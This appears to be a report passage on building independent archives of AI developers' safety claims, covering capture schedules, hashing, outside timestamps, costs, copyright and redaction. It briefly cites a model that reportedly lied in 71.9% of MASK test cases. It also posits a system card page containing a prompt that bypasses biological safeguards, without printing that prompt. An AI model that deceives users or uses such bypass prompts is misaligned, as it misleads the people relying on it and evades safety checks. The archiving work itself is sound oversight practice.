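For each document, a contributor writes a short file giving the document's address and identifying the part of the page that contains the terms. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* explains that the software keeps the page as received, extracts the terms, and records a new version only if they have changed. If a contributor selected the wrong part of the page, someone can correct the file and extract the text again from the old captures. The main limitation is that terms of service rarely contain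 test scores or safety thresholds.

The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower is closer to the subject, because it follows safety policies and also reports when a company seems to have broken one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case from August 2025. xAI had adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to a coding model. Software that compares versions of a policy would have missed this because the text hadn't changed.

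ConductAtlas sells monitoring to lawyers and compliance staff. Its archive is free to read, and its *Governance Monitoring* advertises alerts for up to 25 platforms at $19 a month. In October 2026, its *AI governance observatory* listed 59 AI platforms, with 17 documents from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic and five from xAI. Google DeepMind had one document, marked "Monitoring pending".

ConductAtlas' *Methodology* says most captures happen at about 06:00 UTC (2 a.m. on the US east coast in summer). A daily visit at that hour would have missed OpenAI's temporary Astra figures. ConductAtlas stores the original file with its hash, address, capture time and server headers. It creates a new version only when a text comparison finds a substantive change, so a software error could leave a changed file out of the archive.

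ConductAtlas' *Enterprise & institutional* promises lawyers "exhibit-ready evidence", but the methodology page doesn't mention an outside timestamp, and the company controls both the files and the hashes. A matching Wayback Machine capture would be stronger evidence, but the methodology page promises a reference to one only "where available".

Zhu's collection of safety frameworks is a research dataset, not a monitoring service. Copies are on GitHub and on Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. The table compares the four projects. The Watchtower column relies on the accounts by Gallagher and Zhu. "Not stated" means the project's description doesn't cover the point.

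| | Open Terms Archive | Watchtower | ConductAtlas | Zhu's collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Terms and policies of 12 AI services | AI safety policies, including apparent breaches | Terms and policies of 59 AI platforms | Safety frameworks of 12 developers |
| How often | Twice a day | Not stated | Daily | Collected for one study; no schedule for updates |
| Original files kept | Yes | Not stated | Yes, for each recorded version | Yes |
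| Hashes dated by an outside party | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Only by the Zenodo deposit, for the whole collection |
| Where copies are | Server in Bremen and public repositories | Not stated | Cloudflare storage, with some pages also in the Wayback Machine | GitHub and Zenodo |
| How it explains changes | Comparisons and short memos | Written analysis | Automated summaries and severity ratings | A coded entry for each commitment |

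An archive of developers' claims needs both frequent captures of launch posts and system cards and a date from an outside source for each hash, but none of these descriptions combines the two.

### A working procedure

The steps below follow an invented system card for Heron 3, the next model from Alder Labs.

1. Choose addresses. The archivist lists each developer's safety framework, system cards, news page, model documentation and release notes, including the pages that link to PDFs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview seems to exist at two file addresses, and a monitor that watched only one PDF could miss a replacement at the other. Alder's list has 25 addresses.
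2. Watch for launches. Software checks the news pages and company social media accounts every few minutes. After a launch it captures the relevant pages every 15 minutes for six hours, then hourly for 42 hours. Alder publishes Heron 3's system card, a 90-page PDF labelled version 1.0, at 1 p.m. on 8 September, and the software finds it at 1:04.
3. Capture from several places. Computers in Frankfurt and Chicago fetch the card through different internet providers, in case the site treats visitors differently, and the archivist asks the Wayback Machine for its own capture. All three PDFs are identical.
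4. Keep the original files and extract the claims. The archivist saves the WARC files, the PDF and a screenshot of the launch page, then enters each important claim in a table with its exact words and page number. For test scores, Reuel and colleagues' public database suggests further details to record, such as the output length and how the harness handles context. Page 14 of Alder's card states: "An outside laboratory ran all our biological-risk tests."
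5. Hash the files. A program calculates a SHA-256 hash for every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It also hashes the text of each page of the card separately, in case the archive later has to withhold one.
6. Obtain outside timestamps. Two unconnected authorities timestamp the manifest's hash at 1:09 p.m., and the archivist adds a Bitcoin anchor as a backup.
7. Enter the capture in a numbered public log that the archive has named in advance. The card becomes entry 1204. The entry contains the address, capture time and hashes, but not the text. Failed visits get entries too.
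8. Deposit copies with unconnected institutions. The archivist sends the files to two libraries in different countries, with separate staff and funders. Two accounts at one cloud company wouldn't be independent.
9. Compare versions. On 14 September the PDF at the same address has a new hash, though its cover still gives version 1.0. A text comparison finds two corrected spellings and a changed word on page 14, where the laboratory now ran "most" of the tests. The archivist judges this change to be material and logs the new file as entry 1377.
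10. Ask the developer for comment. The archivist first captures the card again, because Alder might edit it after receiving the question. The email quotes both sentences, asks which tests the laboratory didn't run, and gives Alder two working days. Alder replies that the laboratory ran nine of the eleven tests and that the first version was a mistake. The archive publishes the full reply beside the two sentences.
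11. Publish corrections. The archive's notice has the headline "Alder cuts outside testing", which is wrong because Alder changed its description of the tests, not the tests. The archivist adds a dated correction with the reason and leaves the old headline readable.

An archive may learn more by asking a developer for comment more than once. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports that Google replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also carried out more safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think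 had been running on a new model. An archive should log replies like these as carefully as it logs web pages, since they are also claims about a model.

The archivist can send a library a fixed release every month and rely on the timestamps between releases, since depositing every capture immediately would be a lot of work for the library. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a database of projects that involve the public in AI, uses periodic releases so that a citation always leads to the same data, even as corrections accumulate. A library that wants more than the monthly releases could run a complete mirror, which Software Heritage, an archive of source code, suggests to its heavy users in its *Terms of use for bulk access*.

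### Storage and labour

The estimate below covers twelve developers over one year. The quantities in the middle column are assumptions, which an archivist should replace with real figures after a few months.

| Item | Assumptions | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Routine captures | 12 developers × 25 addresses × 2 visits a day × 2 places | 438,000 captures |
| Launch captures | 72 launches × 10 addresses × 66 visits × 2 places | 95,040 captures |
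| Storage | 533,040 captures × 5 MB × 3 copies | 8 TB |
| Checking alerts | 300 addresses × 12 alerts × 5 minutes | 300 hours |
| Extracting claims | 72 launches × 8 hours | 576 hours |
| Comparing safety frameworks | 12 revisions × 20 hours | 240 hours |
| Requests for comment and corrections | 50 cases × 3 hours | 150 hours |
| Maintaining the software | 5 hours a week | 260 hours |

The total is 1,526 hours, or nearly one full-time job. At an assumed $50 an hour, the labour would cost about $76,000. Keeping 8 TB online for a year at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month would cost $1,920. Storing unchanged files only once would reduce the storage cost, but would save little relative to the whole budget.

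The estimate for comparing frameworks is based on Zhu's study, which found an average of about 59 commitments per revision. If two people each spend ten minutes on every commitment, a revision takes about 20 hours. The eight hours allowed for extracting claims may be too few. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a model whose card is 244 pages long, and just reading it at two minutes a page would take all eight hours. The time needed for alerts is hard to predict. If each took 15 minutes instead of five, the archive would need another 600 hours.

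A small group can start with the 260 hours of maintenance and let software do the capturing, hashing and logging. People can wait to read an old system card until a dispute arises, but only if someone saved it while it was available. Maintenance is necessary because captures stop working when websites change. Open Terms Archive, for example, asks volunteers to help "restore failing terms".

### Copyright and site terms

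Developers usually own the copyright in their system cards and frameworks, so an archive that republishes whole documents needs permission or a legal exception. In the United States the main exception is fair use, which courts decide case by case. An archive has a good argument, since it copies free documents to show what a company claimed and doesn't compete with them commercially, but it can't be certain of winning. EU law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, but this doesn't by itself allow them to put the copies online.

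A cautious archive can publish hashes, short quotations and descriptions of changes, which carry much less risk than complete copies, and let researchers consult the full files on request. Zhu went further and released the documents for research verification, with an open licence on the coding data but not on the developers' texts. Katzenbach, Kopps and colleagues (2023), in *Platform Governance Archive (PGA) v1*, also put an open licence on their dataset of platform policies, but such a licence can't grant rights that belong to the platforms.

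A website's terms may forbid automated collection even where copyright law allows copying. The legal risk is greater if the archivist must create an account and click "I agree" than if the page is open to everyone. An archive should take legal advice before collecting from pages that require a login, save the terms that applied on the day of collection, and keep its request rate low enough not to burden the site.

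Developers could end most of this uncertainty by allowing anyone to keep and republish unmodified copies of their safety documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain, so anyone can already copy it freely.

### Withholding text without hiding the removal

An archive sometimes has good reason to withhold text that a developer has published. A system card might name a private person or explain how to get dangerous information from a model. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. An archive should be more sceptical of the commercial reason when the developer has already published the text, because a company could use it to remove an embarrassing score.

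The simplest way to protect personal data is not to collect it. An archive of developers' claims doesn't need users' conversations. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances, with exceptions for some research and public-interest archiving. The archivist should keep names and other personal details out of the public log, since nobody can remove them later without breaking the log's proofs.

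Suppose page 52 of Heron 3's system card contains a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards on biological questions. Alder notices on 10 September and asks the archive to remove it. The archivist consults a biosecurity specialist, who agrees, and then takes these steps:

1. Leave entry 1204 in the log with its hashes and timestamps.
2. Move the full file to encrypted storage and ask the two libraries to restrict access to their copies.
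3. Publish a copy without page 52 and log it as a new entry that refers to entry 1204.
4. Put a removal notice where the full file used to be.

The notice could read: "We withheld page 52 of entry 1204 on 10 September because it contains a prompt that bypasses a safeguard. Alder Labs requested this, and an outside specialist agreed. Two libraries hold the full file. We will review the decision on 10 March." Before publishing the notice, the archivist should warn other archives that have the card, because readers could use the notice to find the prompt in their copies.

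A reader can't check the redacted copy against the full file's hash in entry 1204, but can check it against a Merkle root in the same entry. When the archivist captured the card, a program added a different secret random value to the text of each page, hashed the result, and combined the 90 hashes in a Merkle tree to produce this root. The archive can now release the text and random values for 89 pages, and only the hash for page 52. If a reader calculates the same root from these, the text of the 89 pages hasn't changed since the archivist logged it, which a root calculated after Alder's request couldn't prove.

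The random values prevent people from guessing withheld content. Without them, if the archive withheld only a test score between 0.0 and 100.0, someone could hash the page with each of the 1,001 possible scores until one matched. The ordinary hash of a short HTML file has the same weakness. For such files, the public log should contain a hash of the file combined with a random value. The archive can release that value with the file if it has nothing to withhold.

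Anthropic has used a similar method for software vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that more than 99% of them were still unpatched at the announcement on 7 April 2026. Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to the undisclosed details and promised to release them after the vulnerabilities were fixed. An archive's review date serves the same purpose, because page 52 can become public again once Alder has fixed the safeguard.

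If a court orders the archive and both libraries to destroy the full file, the hash can stay in the log, since it doesn't reveal the text. Anyone who still has a copy could use the hash to show that the copy is genuine.

### Errors and funding

An archive needs different rules for correcting its captures and its interpretations. Zhu's policy is never to alter a developer's document and to record each correction to the data with its date and reason. If Alder replaces a PDF, the new file gets its own entry. The archivist can revise a judgement that a change was material, but readers should still be able to see the first judgement. *Voices in the Loop* also records who made an edit, when known, which makes it easier to find other mistakes by the same person. Before the archive accuses a company of weakening a promise, a second person should read both versions.

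People who pay for an archive may care what it finds. ConductAtlas relies on subscriptions and states that the platforms it tracks don't pay for coverage or control its analysis. But Anthropic's Claude models help to rate the severity of policy changes, including Anthropic's own. Readers can't rule out bias in these ratings without another reviewer, though Claude's involvement doesn't show that they are biased. The Midas Project campaigns as well as monitors, and one of its stated aims is to "counter corporate propaganda". A developer could reasonably question the group's interpretation of a policy, but that is no reason to reject a capture that others can verify.

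An archive could also favour a funder without falsifying anything, by capturing the funder's pages less often than a rival's. It should publish the list of web addresses it captures and its schedule for visiting them, and use the same rules for every developer. It should name its funders and limit how much any one contributes, perhaps to a fifth of the budget. Open Terms Archive already makes its budget public.

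### Should developers deposit their own documents?

Developers have every version of their documents, including those that crawlers miss, and could deposit them in an archive at almost no cost. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that developers generate system cards automatically when they build an AI system and sign them as they would sign software. The program that generates the cards could also send each signed card to an outside archive, labeled with the version of the system it describes.

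Some developers might prefer to keep the archive themselves. In its *Snapshot archive*, Anthropic promises to keep every published version of a page "byte-for-byte at a dated path", so readers can check old figures. This is useful, but Anthropic controls the server and could withdraw old versions, as it did with its Frontier Compliance Framework. The founders of the Platform Governance Archive wanted data on platforms' rules that didn't depend on the companies' own archives.

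An outside deposit is better, but independent captures should continue. Alder could deposit a tidied version, leave out a launch table that was online for two hours, or block crawlers on the grounds that its deposits make them unnecessary. An archive should accept the documents and compare them with what it captured. If Alder deposits only the version of the Heron 3 card with "most" on page 14 and calls it version 1.0, entry 1204 will show that an earlier version 1.0 had "all".
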